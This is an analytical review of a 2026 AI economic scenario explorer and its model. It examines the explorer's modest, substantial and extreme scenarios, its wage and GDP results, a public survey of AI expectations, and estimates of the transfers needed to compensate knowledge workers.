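AI could also differ from earlier technologies by making other occupations pay much more. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) is mainly about lost consumer spending, which the explorer leaves out, but it mentions skilled jobs building data centers and energy infrastructure as a possible route to higher pay. Even so, it finds little evidence so far that people displaced by AI will avoid the large, lasting losses that displaced workers suffered in the past.

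As a rough calculation, suppose people who change groups earn 15 percent less than others in their new occupation. In the substantial scenario, they would earn about 10 percent less than on the no-AI path, instead of the 6 percent more they would earn without that pay gap. In the extreme scenario, they would still earn 14 percent more than on the no-AI path, because pay in other occupations rises so much. But in reality the workers most exposed to AI start out better paid, so a lawyer who becomes an electrician's apprentice could take a large pay cut even in the extreme scenario.

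The national averages would change much less. The same 15 percent loss would lower the average wage in 2030 by about 0.3 percent in the substantial scenario and 1 percent in the extreme one, because only 1.8 and 5.2 percent of workers have changed groups by then. Leaving out these losses is therefore a small problem when using the explorer to estimate average pay, but a serious one when using it to judge how much displaced workers would lose. Several economists who reviewed the model raised this, and Anthropic lists it among the criticisms it hasn't yet addressed.

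### Changing occupation without becoming unemployed

In the model, everyone who changes groups is unemployed in between. In reality, a bank's office manager can accept a job running a construction site before leaving the bank, and a student who would have become a programmer can train as an electrician instead. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that much of the past shift between occupations came from people entering and leaving the labor force, but they focus on displaced workers who have to search for new jobs.

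This probably makes unemployment too high in the substantial scenario. According to the technical report, about 5 percent of workers leave the labor force each year. Even if the rate is a third lower in knowledge work, as it is for job separations in general, about 12 percent of knowledge workers would leave between mid-2026 and 2030. That is three times the scenario's 3.9 percent fall in knowledge employment. If enough young people chose other occupations, knowledge work could shrink that much without any experienced worker having to change groups. In the extreme scenario, knowledge employment falls by 21.5 percent, so retirement and young people's choices could account for only part of the decline.

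In the model, displaced workers also never stop looking for work. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) estimates from the January 2024 survey of displaced workers that about 8 percent of them leave the labor force, with rates of 18 percent among those aged 55 to 67 and 4 percent among those under 35. If 8 percent of the people displaced in the extreme scenario stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about a percentage point lower, but no more people would have jobs.

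## The three built-in scenarios, and what each assumption contributes

Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios each change all the main assumptions at once. The table gives the inputs for 2030 and the model's results for the start of that year. The figures for GDP and pay are percentage differences from the no-AI path.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
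| Capability share (m) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption share (d) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New-task ratio (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed, per month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth in the last year, % | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
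| Knowledge workers' pay | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other workers' pay | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Average pay | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Labor share, % of income | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Knowledge workers' unemployment, % | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Without AI, the model's economy grows 2 percent a year, so the modest scenario's gain is equal to about ten months of ordinary growth. The gain is equal to four years of growth in the substantial scenario and fourteen in the extreme one. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027.

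Anthropic describes the economy in the substantial scenario as growing at twice its normal rate, which is right on average. In the chart that accompanies Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, GDP rises from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $36.3 trillion four years later, or roughly 4 percent a year. Growth in the final year exceeds the 4.7 percent that Korinek and colleagues give for the best year of the dot-com boom. They also point out that the labor share falls nearly as far in this scenario as it did in the four decades after 1980.

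### How the scenarios compare with published forecasts

Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios broadly correspond to the range of published predictions, and they name the forecasts that each scenario resembles. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects figures for most of those forecasts. The table lists each scenario with the forecasts it resembles and the available figures.

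| Forecast | Scenario | What AI adds to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Modest | 0.07 points (TFP) |
| OECD, 2024 | Modest | 0.25 to 0.6 points (TFP) |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Substantial | just under 1.5 points (output per worker) |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | Substantial | 2.8 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Substantial | 0.68 to 1.3 points |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Substantial | 0.1 to 0.6 points |
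| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Substantial | 0.15 points |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Extreme | growth reaches 18 percent |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | Extreme | growth reaches 30 percent |

In the explorer, AI raises annual GDP growth between 2024 and 2030 by an average of 0.3 percentage points in the modest scenario, 1.3 points in the substantial one and 4.7 points in the extreme one.

The modest scenario resembles Daron Acemoglu's calculation in both its inputs and its result. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do 20 percent of tasks, that firms would find it profitable for 23 percent of those, and that it would cut labor costs by 27 percent. The scenario's values are 20, 20 and 26 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as a rise in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the next decade. The modest scenario reaches 1.6 percent by 2030, roughly four years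 before that decade ends.

The official US projection is also below the modest scenario. According to the think tank Third Way, the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to raise annual TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade. In the last year of the modest scenario, AI adds 0.2 points.

Several of the forecasts matched to the substantial scenario fit the modest one better. The clearest case is the forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and add 0.18 percentage points to TFP growth in 2030. Korinek and colleagues cite a different paper from the group, by Arnon and Kent Smetters, which may contain higher numbers.

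Arnon's projection differs from the substantial scenario mainly in its timing. He starts from the same feasibility ratings as Acemoglu but counts 40 percent of the economy as exposed to AI instead of 20. The raters sorted tasks into five bands by how much of the work AI could do, and Arnon includes the 50 to 90 percent band, which Acemoglu left out. Like Acemoglu, he assumes firms will eventually automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks, so AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP, a share he expects to grow. He projects that TFP will be nearly 3 percent higher by 2055, while the substantial scenario has a gain of 3.1 percent by 2030.

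Goldman Sachs' forecast has a similar problem. Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years "following widespread adoption". Korinek and colleagues use the 1.5 points for the years to 2030, when adoption in their own scenario is only 40 percent. When Goldman Sachs attached dates to its forecast, it expected AI to add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034, a level the modest scenario reaches in 2029.

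Goldman's jobs forecast is harder to match to a scenario. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, about 11 million jobs, over the long term. The explorer's net displacement by 2030 is 2.5 percent of workers in the substantial scenario and 13.5 percent in the extreme one.

Many forecasts fall in the gap between the modest and substantial scenarios. Six years at the OECD's rates would raise TFP by 1.5 to 3.7 percent, compared with 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 3.1 percent in the substantial one. Six years at Aghion and Bunel's rates would raise output by 4 to 8 percent. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, which would leave output about 3.5 percent higher than if it grew at the past decade's 1.8 percent. No built-in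 scenario gives a GDP gain between 1.6 and 8.3 percent, so a visitor who finds these figures reasonable has to set the inputs by hand.

The forecasts behind the extreme scenario show similar growth but different outcomes for workers. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, everyone keeps a job but pay collapses, while in the explorer, unemployment triples but average pay rises, largely because AI can't do physical work and people who can do it become scarce. Not all of these models match their builders' own expectations. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he doesn't personally predict 30 percent annual growth in the US over the next ten years. Korinek and colleagues also mention *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about AI systems that take over AI research, but don't use a growth figure from it.

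### Why "flat" wages still rise

Anthropic describes knowledge workers' wages as "essentially flat" in the substantial scenario and writes that they "fall by more than 10%" in the extreme one. Journalists repeated the point about flat wages. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* says knowledge workers' wages "barely move" while the economy grows, and the summary of Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* mentions "flat wages".

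But Anthropic's wage chart shows pay as "percent above the same economy without AI", and in that economy real pay grows 1.67 percent a year, or 6 percent from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. Pay that ends up 0.3 percent below the no-AI path has therefore still risen about 5.7 percent (1.060 × 0.997 = 1.057). The table uses the same calculation for every scenario and leaves out AI's effect on pay up to mid-2026, which is only about 0.1 percent in the model.

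| Change in real pay, mid-2026 to 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers | +6.0% | +6.4% | +5.7% | −6.2% |
| Other workers | +6.0% | +7.2% | +12.3% | +41.6% |

Anthropic's wording makes both scenarios sound worse for knowledge workers than they are. In the extreme one, their real pay falls by about 6 percent, not by more than 10. The technical report understates this cut by calling their pay "slightly lower" than in mid-2026.

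The pay of people who have jobs leaves out the unemployed. Knowledge workers' combined earnings, which count the unemployed at zero, end up 4.6 percent below the no-AI path in the substantial scenario and 31 percent below it in the extreme one. Without AI, combined earnings would have grown by about 7 percent from mid-2026, partly because the labor force grows, so they rise by about 2 percent over that period in the substantial scenario and fall by about 26 percent in the extreme one.

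These results all depend on the assumption that pay would grow 1.67 percent a year without AI, which Korinek and colleagues base on postwar productivity growth. If it grew by only 0.5 percent a year, knowledge workers in the substantial scenario would be about 1.5 percent better off in 2030 than in mid-2026, and "flat" would be a fair description of their pay.

### Working out the substantial scenario by hand

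Each scenario changes all the assumptions at once, so the results don't show which assumption causes which effect. Proposition 1 in the technical report can be used to work this out with a pocket calculator. It is an exact solution of the model without job search, so everyone who wants a job has one. The arithmetic is simplest if investors can supply unlimited capital at an unchanged price and AI has no effect on research.

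It starts with x = e^(−a/2), the ratio of spending on an instance that AI performs to spending on one it doesn't touch. With a gain of 0.45, x is 0.80. The instance costs 36 percent less, people buy 25 percent more of it, and total spending on it falls by a fifth. The share of all task instances that AI performs is md, here 0.12.

1. **Labor share.** AI does 0.75 × 0.12 = 9 percent of people's former work alone. Owners of capital collect 0.80 of what each of those instances used to cost, and new tasks return 0.25 to workers:

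   labor share = 0.60 × [1 − ψmd(x − ρ)] = 0.60 × [1 − 0.09 × 0.55] = 0.570

   This is 0.951 of its starting value.

2. **Employment outside knowledge work.** AI reduces the amount of labor that knowledge tasks need, and the people it frees take jobs elsewhere. Employment in other occupations is multiplied by

   n = 1 / (1 − md[1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ)x]) = 1 / (1 − 0.12 × 0.613) = 1.079

3. **Average wage.** Other occupations hire 7.9 percent more people only if the economy has grown enough to buy what they produce. Combining that condition with the labor share gives

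   wage = (n × 0.951)² = 1.053

   The square comes from the elasticity of substitution. The exponent is 1/(1 − σ), and σ is 0.5.

4. **GDP.** If the average wage is 5.3 percent higher and workers receive a smaller part of output, output must have grown by more than the wage:

   GDP = 1.053 / 0.951 = 1.108, before rounding

GDP is therefore 10.8 percent and the average wage 5.3 percent above the no-AI path, and the labor share is 57.0 percent. When Korinek and colleagues ran their full model with unlimited capital, the corresponding figures were 10.0, 5.6 and 57.0 percent. The hand calculation gives a higher GDP mainly because it includes no extra unemployment.

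### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the substantial scenario and changes one input to its extreme value. The first three columns of results use the formulas above. The last two solve the same equations with the model's default capital supply elasticity of 3, so higher demand for equipment raises its price. These calculations aren't in the technical report.

| Input moved to its extreme value | GDP, unlimited capital | Average wage | Labor share | GDP, default capital | Average wage |
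|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10.8% | +5.3% | 57.0% | +8.9% | +1.7% |
| Capability, 0.30 to 0.50 | +19.2% | +9.4% | 55.1% | +15.5% | +2.7% |
| Adoption, 0.40 to 0.60 | +17.0% | +8.3% | 55.6% | +13.8% | +2.5% |
| Gain per task, 0.45 to 0.80 | +13.0% | +8.8% | 57.7% | +11.1% | +5.1% |
| Automation share, 0.75 to 0.90 | +12.0% | +5.3% | 56.4% | +9.8% | +1.2% |
| New-task ratio, 0.25 to 0 | +13.6% | +5.4% | 55.7% | +10.9% | +0.5% |
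| All five | +57.9% | +29.4% | 49.1% | +43.3% | +6.5% |

Capability and adoption together determine how much work AI does, and each raises GDP far more than any other input. Capability seems to matter more than adoption only because the extreme scenario raises capability by two thirds and adoption by half.

Raising the automation share mostly moves income from workers to owners of capital. With unlimited capital, raising it to 0.90 adds 1.2 points to GDP and almost nothing to the average wage, so the extra output goes to the owners of the additional machines. With the default capital setting, the average wage falls by about half a percent. Removing new tasks works the same way, but workers lose more because it removes work that would otherwise have come back to them.

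Among the first three inputs, the gain per task raises GDP the least, but with the default capital supply it raises pay the most. When AI spreads to more tasks, firms need more equipment and bid up its price, which uses up much of what workers would have gained. The saving from AI getting better at tasks it already does requires little additional equipment. The fourth question therefore matters most to a visitor who cares mainly about wages, although most public debate is about what AI can do and how fast firms will adopt it.

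The inputs don't move by equal amounts, which affects this ranking. If capital is unlimited and each input rises by a tenth instead, capability and adoption each add 1.2 points to GDP, the automation share adds 0.6 and the gain per task adds 0.3. The automation share then matters more for output than the gain per task does, but it still adds almost nothing to pay.

The last row shows that the assumptions reinforce one another. With unlimited capital, the five changes add a total of 21 points to GDP when made separately, but 47 when made together. For example, more autonomous AI with no new tasks for people has a much larger effect when AI performs 30 percent of all task instances than when it performs 12 percent.

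Delays in finding work reduce this gain. These formulas assume everyone is employed, so they leave out the search discount and the posting speed. In the full model with the default capital supply, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32.4 percent above the no-AI path instead of 43.3 percent, so slow job changes lower GDP by about 8 percent. In the substantial scenario, they lower it by about half a percent.

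The extreme scenario combines very capable, widely used AI with the most disruptive way of using it, and none of the three scenarios combines such AI with a less disruptive use. If the extreme scenario's capability, adoption and gain per task were combined with the modest scenario's automation share and new-task ratio, GDP would be 24 percent above the no-AI path, the average wage would be 17.5 percent above it, and workers would keep 57 percent of national income, assuming the default capital supply and full employment. The economy would be smaller than in the extreme scenario, but the average worker would be considerably better off.

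This combination may be hard to reach, since AI that can do most knowledge work well probably needs less help from people. But the extreme scenario's low labor share comes largely from its assumptions about autonomy and new tasks, and a user can disagree with those while accepting all of its assumptions about AI's abilities.

### What reviewers made of the outer scenarios

Some economists who commented on the draft told Anthropic that the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data. Korinek and colleagues kept both scenarios and write that none of the three can be ruled out today.

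The first group can point out that this scenario needs every input to reach its extreme value by 2030, which would be very improbable if the inputs were independent. But the inputs are linked, because self-improving AI, which Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require, would raise capability, autonomy and the gain per task at the same time.

Adoption is different because better AI doesn't by itself change a hospital's procedures or a bank's contracts. If adoption stays at 0.40 and the other four inputs take their extreme values, GDP in the same calculation is 26 percent above the no-AI path instead of 43 percent. The scenario also needs an implausible amount of new equipment within four years. As a forecast for 2030, it looks more like a thought experiment, though it would be less far-fetched for a later year. It is also cautious in one way, since it assumes people still do all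 physical work.

The reviewers who find the modest scenario too low have a good case against its inputs. It holds the gain per task at 0.30, so between mid-2026 and 2030 AI gets no better at the work it already does. Its capability share is at the low end of ratings that describe early-2023 language models. Under the model's first-order equations, AI has already raised GDP by about 0.6 percent in this scenario by mid-2026, so it adds only about one more percentage point over the following three and a half years.

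The modest scenario's result is easier to defend than its inputs, because low adoption could produce a similar result even with strong AI. If AI became as capable, useful and autonomous as in the substantial scenario but adoption stayed at its mid-2026 level of 10 percent, GDP in 2030 would be only about 2 percent above the no-AI path.

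## What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues asked the US public the explorer's five questions, which were about AI and how long it takes to find a job, and ran the answers through the model. They found that the median respondent's answers are consistent with the substantial scenario, one of the three they built. NPR wrote that the average respondent "projects" a significant boost to growth and substantial disruption for workers in fields sensitive to AI, but those projections came from running the answers through the model.

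### Who answered

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed its online panel of US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, in eight daily samples of about 2,000. Some people answered more than once, and counting only each person's first response left 10,980 respondents. Morning Consult screened the responses for speed and attention and weighted them to match the adult population by age, gender, education, race, region and income.

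Each person answered questions about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random. The model requires values for 2030, so it uses only the half of the sample asked about that year. Korinek and colleagues computed outcomes for the 3,259 people in that half, about six in ten, who answered all five questions.

People who did not remain in the survey may have different views from those who did. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same respondents with Anthropic's staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of that study, reports that 12 to 21 percent of the public chose "not sure" on any given question. Panel members also signed up online, so the survey misses adults who don't use the internet, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

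The capability question asked when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. In the order in which respondents ranked their difficulty, the tasks were:

1. writing routine business emails and documents
2. doing a small business's monthly bookkeeping
3. preparing a personal tax return
4. drafting and negotiating a routine commercial contract
5. building and maintaining a working software product
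6. designing, running and writing up a publishable scientific study
7. running a small online business at a profit with no employees
8. making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

Korinek and colleagues give detailed results for four of them.

| Percent of respondents | AI already can | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business emails | 53 | 65 | 75 | 19 |
| Software product | 24 | 38 | 58 | 27 |
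| Online business | 19 | 32 | 52 | 32 |
| Nobel-level discovery | 12 | 22 | 39 | 40 |

Only about a fifth of respondents think AI will make a Nobel-level discovery, but after 2030. People therefore disagree more about whether AI will ever make such discoveries than about when. Even on routine emails, 19 percent think AI will never match a professional, while 53 percent think it already does.

### From answers to model inputs

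The table gives the answers of an invented respondent, an office manager, to show how Korinek and colleagues turn answers into model inputs.

| Question | Her answer | Model input |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI will do six of the eight tasks by 2030 | m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.624 = 0.44 |
| Adoption | people will regularly use AI for 25–49 percent of the tasks it can do | d = 0.37, the middle of the range |
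| Autonomy | a mix of arrangements for five tasks | ψ = 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Productivity | a task suited to AI takes about half the time | a = ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 |
| Adjustment | a displaced worker needs 7–12 months to find a job in a new occupation | μ = 0.17 × 3/9.5 = 0.05 |

In the first row, the factor of 0.95 excludes the 5 percent of knowledge work that people will continue to do in person, and 0.624 is knowledge workers' share of employment. The capability shares in the three built-in scenarios correspond to about three, four and seven tasks on this scale.

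The autonomy question covers emails, bookkeeping, tax returns, contracts and software. A task counts as 1 if AI does it alone, 0.5 if AI does most of it while workers check, and 0 if workers do most of it with AI's help. Tasks that workers do alone are left out of the score. The office manager expects AI to write emails alone (1), to do most of the bookkeeping and tax returns (0.5 each) and to help with contracts (0). She expects people to write software without AI, so only the other four tasks count and her score is 2 out of 4.

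Given her answers and assuming everyone is employed, the model's equations put GDP about 13 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, compared with 8.9 percent for the substantial scenario. She expects slightly less adoption and less automation than that scenario assumes, but more abilities and larger savings from AI.

### The economies the answers produce

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 respondents. The table gives the median of each input and result, the range that contains the middle half of respondents, and the substantial scenario for comparison. GDP and pay are shown as percentage differences from the no-AI path.

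| | Median | Middle half | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Capability share (m) | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Adoption share (d) | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 | 0.45 |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 | 0.08 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP | +8.6 | +3 to +19 | +8.3 |
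| GDP growth in the last year, % | 5.3 | 3 to 10 | 5.4 |
| Average pay | +2.6 | 0 to +13 | +2.1 |
| Knowledge workers' pay | +0.6 | −2 to +7 | −0.3 |
| Labor share, % of income | 57.2 | 55 to 59 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge employment, % change since mid-2026 | −4.2 | −9 to −1 | −3.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 4.6 | 4 to 6 | 4.6 |

On the explorer's page, Anthropic gives the typical respondent's GDP gain as 10 percent and unemployment as around 5 percent. The higher GDP figure may come from running the model once on the five median answers, which is how the technical report's introduction describes the method. Doing this in a rough calculation with the model's equations gives about 10 percent.

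Anthropic adds that around 10 percent of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario. A quarter gave answers that imply a GDP gain of 19 percent or more, and another quarter gave answers that imply 3 percent or less. Respondents therefore disagree as much as professional forecasters do, which the median doesn't show.

The results are stable over short periods. According to 박정환, Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults in late September, and the median implied growth rate was 5.6 percent, compared with 5.4 percent in the follow-up study's August figures. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 percent. The similarity between the two rounds makes a sampling fluke unlikely, but any flaw in the questions would affect both.

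### Whether the public expects the substantial scenario

The public's median answers match the substantial scenario on adoption and the gain per task but not on the other inputs. Respondents expect more capable AI, with a median capability share closer to the extreme scenario's 0.50, and less automation, with a median automation share close to the modest scenario's 0.50. The first difference raises GDP and the second lowers it, so they partly cancel out. Workers also do somewhat better than in the substantial scenario, with a higher labor share and slightly higher pay in knowledge work.

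Even the match on the gain per task is weaker than it looks. About 30 percent of respondents said AI saves no time on a task suited to it, and 49 percent said it cuts the time at least in half. Only about a fifth chose the option in between, "a little less time", which counts as a gain of 0.22, while the next option, half the time, counts as 0.69. Korinek and colleagues obtained 0.44 by interpolating between these two values, and no answer option corresponds to it.

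A bigger problem with the capability figure is that knowledge workers gave a much lower one for their own work. Morning Consult also asked employed respondents what share of their own working hours goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among knowledge workers was 27 percent, while their answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would reach 71 percent of knowledge work. Korinek and colleagues write that surveys about new technology often find that people expect more change in general than in their own work.

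People may underestimate what AI could do in their own jobs, but there is no evidence that the eight tasks represent knowledge work as a whole. A teacher could believe that AI will handle emails, tax returns and software by 2030 but do little of the work in a classroom. Her estimate for her own hours is closer to what the capability share measures than her answers about those tasks are.

If AI can do 27 percent of knowledge work, the capability share is 0.17, below the modest scenario's 0.20. With the other median answers unchanged and everyone employed, GDP in 2030 would be about 4 percent above the no-AI path instead of 11 percent. This gain is closer to the modest scenario than to the substantial one.

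The adoption question probably raises the result too. It covers the share of tasks for which people will "regularly" use AI, but the model uses the share of task instances done with AI. Someone might expect accountants to use AI regularly for tax returns but still do half of the returns without it.

The productivity question has the opposite bias. It is about how much time today's AI saves, and Korinek and colleagues use the answer as the gain in 2030, which leaves out any improvement respondents expect before then. In the extreme scenario, the gain rises by 0.35 between mid-2026 and 2030. Adding that to the public's median would raise the GDP gain from about 11 to 15 percent in the same calculation. But the question covers tasks that AI is well suited for, such as summarizing a document, and the average saving across all the tasks AI can affect is probably smaller.

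Applying today's time savings to 2030 produces especially odd results for the 30 percent who said AI saves no time. Many of them may expect wide adoption by 2030 because they think later versions will be useful. The model combines that adoption with a gain of zero, an extreme case of so-so automation. If such a respondent gives the median answer to everything else, GDP ends up about 5 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage about 3 percent below it. Probably no one who gave those answers had that economy in mind.

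Settings that the five questions don't cover, such as the capital supply elasticity, stayed at the substantial scenario's values. This pulls the results toward that scenario, particularly for pay. With the public's median answers and everyone employed, the average wage is slightly below the no-AI path if the capital supply elasticity is 1, about 4 percent above it at the default of 3, and nearly 8 percent above if capital is unlimited. The survey therefore can't show whether the public expects AI to raise or lower pay.

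### Asking people about growth directly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people directly what they expect for the economy. The survey covered economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that it ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 401 members of the public.

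The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, which is close to the modest scenario. The explorer's model derives much faster growth from the public's answers, averaging about 4 percent a year from mid-2026 to 2030 and reaching 5.3 percent in the last year before 2030. The average is the fairer comparison with the median forecast.

The later date of Anthropic's survey may explain part of the gap, since AI improved considerably in between. Members of the public may also have little sense of what an extra percentage point of growth means, although economists, who do understand this, gave the same median. On average, the economists assigned a 61.4 percent probability to "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the moderate case, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. The economists still forecast low growth because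 of slow adoption, an aging population, possible infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

The explorer can represent this combination of views. If AI becomes as capable and useful as the public's median answers suggest but adoption stays at 10 percent, a rough calculation with the model's equations gives growth of about 2.5 percent a year.

But adoption may not explain the whole disagreement. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts assuming rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Such AI would be more capable than the AI in the explorer's extreme scenario, which leaves physical work to people. Economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent, while growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent. Either they expect most of that capability to go unused for a long time, or they think the economy would respond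 much less than it does in the explorer's model.

The public's direct answers about jobs are also gloomier than the model's results. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey by Axios and the polling company CivicScience in which more than 7,300 US adults expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. When the model uses the median answers from Anthropic's survey, knowledge work shrinks but employment elsewhere grows, so overall unemployment rises by less than a percentage point.

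### AI experts and economists

According to NPR, the team behind the explorer says that AI experts tend to expect AI to spread faster than economists do. The growth forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues offer little support for this. If people at AI companies expected much faster adoption, they should also have forecast higher growth, but their median growth forecast was the same as the economists'. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

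This is an indirect test, because the study's progress scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The groups were also small (69 economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts, by Wladawsky-Berger's count), so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Anthropic's staff expect far more from AI than the public does. In an internal poll in August, 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions as the public. Sacher and colleagues report that 91 percent of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. According to 박정환, the median employee's answers imply GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, above even the extreme scenario.

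Beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute the most to that figure, more than faster adoption does. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. Employees who build AI and use it every day may have a better view of what it can do, but they work at a company where it is unusually useful. Their answers are weak evidence of what AI experts in general think, and the poll didn't include economists for comparison.

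Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among the public and the staff. This suggests that the two groups have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but different expectations of AI itself. The growth figures can't show whether the groups also have similar ideas about how AI affects growth, because the calculation puts everyone's answers through one model, which assumes that everyone agrees on how AI affects the economy. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of both AI progress and its economic effects, and found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it will arrive.

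## What the scenarios are used to argue about policy

In the extreme scenario, the US economy of 2030 is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is almost the same. Other workers gain about as much as knowledge workers lose, and the whole increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate how much the winners would have to pay to make up for knowledge workers' losses in full.

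Without AI, workers receive 60 percent of national income, and 62.4 percent of that goes to knowledge occupations, so their pay is about 37 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario it falls by 31 percent, because wages are lower and there are fewer jobs:

loss = 0.374 × 0.31 = 0.116, or nearly 12 percent of no-AI GDP

The transfer is about $3.9 trillion a year. GDP rises by 32.4 percent, almost three times the loss, so the transfer is about 9 percent of the larger GDP (0.116 / 1.324). Korinek and colleagues compare this to Social Security and Medicare combined, the federal programs for pensions and older people's health care.

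They add that the rest of the economy would still be "more than 20 percent ahead". This seems to subtract the loss twice, since the 32.4 percent already accounts for it. By their own figures, everyone else would have an income about 50 percent above the no-AI path even after paying for the transfer.

The transfer of 9 percent of GDP would restore the pay of knowledge *occupations*, so it does not account for what people earn after moving to other work. Including those earnings lowers the transfer to about 6 percent of GDP, though this is a rough adjustment that is not in the technical report.

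The other adjustment reduces the gain by subtracting the cost of extra capital. The extreme scenario needs 56 percent more capital. At the normal rental price, which covers wear and tear and an ordinary return for investors, the extra capital costs 22.5 percent of no-AI GDP a year. That leaves about 10 points of the 32-point gain. The winners could still compensate knowledge workers in full, but they would have much less left over than the GDP gain alone suggests.

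### Why a smaller boom can be harder to share

Sharing the gains is harder in Korinek and colleagues' less favorable case, which combines the substantial scenario's AI use and savings with heavier automation and scarce capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating the knowledge occupations would take 84 percent of that gain.

The table compares this case with the two larger built-in scenarios. The last row applies the same adjustment for the cost of capital as above.

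| Percent of no-AI GDP, unless stated | Substantial | Scarce capital | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP | 8.3 | 7.2 | 32.4 |
| Loss of pay in knowledge occupations | 1.7 | 6.0 | 11.6 |
| Loss as a share of the gain | 21% | 84% | 36% |
| Transfer as a share of the new GDP | 1.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Gain left after paying for extra capital | 3 | 2 | 10 |

GDP gains are similar in the substantial scenario and the scarce-capital case, but workers lose more than three times as much when capital is scarce. The size of the GDP gain therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to share. Workers' losses depend mostly on how much work AI takes over and how expensive equipment becomes, while the GDP gain depends on how much AI saves on each task. AI can take over a lot of work while saving little on it, which is the "so-so" automation described earlier, but the saving in the scarce-capital case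 isn't especially small, since a dollar still buys 57 percent more of the work.

The politics would probably be harder too. In the extreme scenario, workers outside knowledge work gain a lot and could share the cost. In the scarce-capital case they gain less than 2 percent of GDP, so nearly all the money would have to come from owners of capital. But when the supply of capital responds little to its return, taxing that return discourages less investment.

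### Whether growth would pay for the transfer

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the Anthropic Institute, told NPR that the growth in the extreme scenario would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and that "policymakers should get ready to spend".

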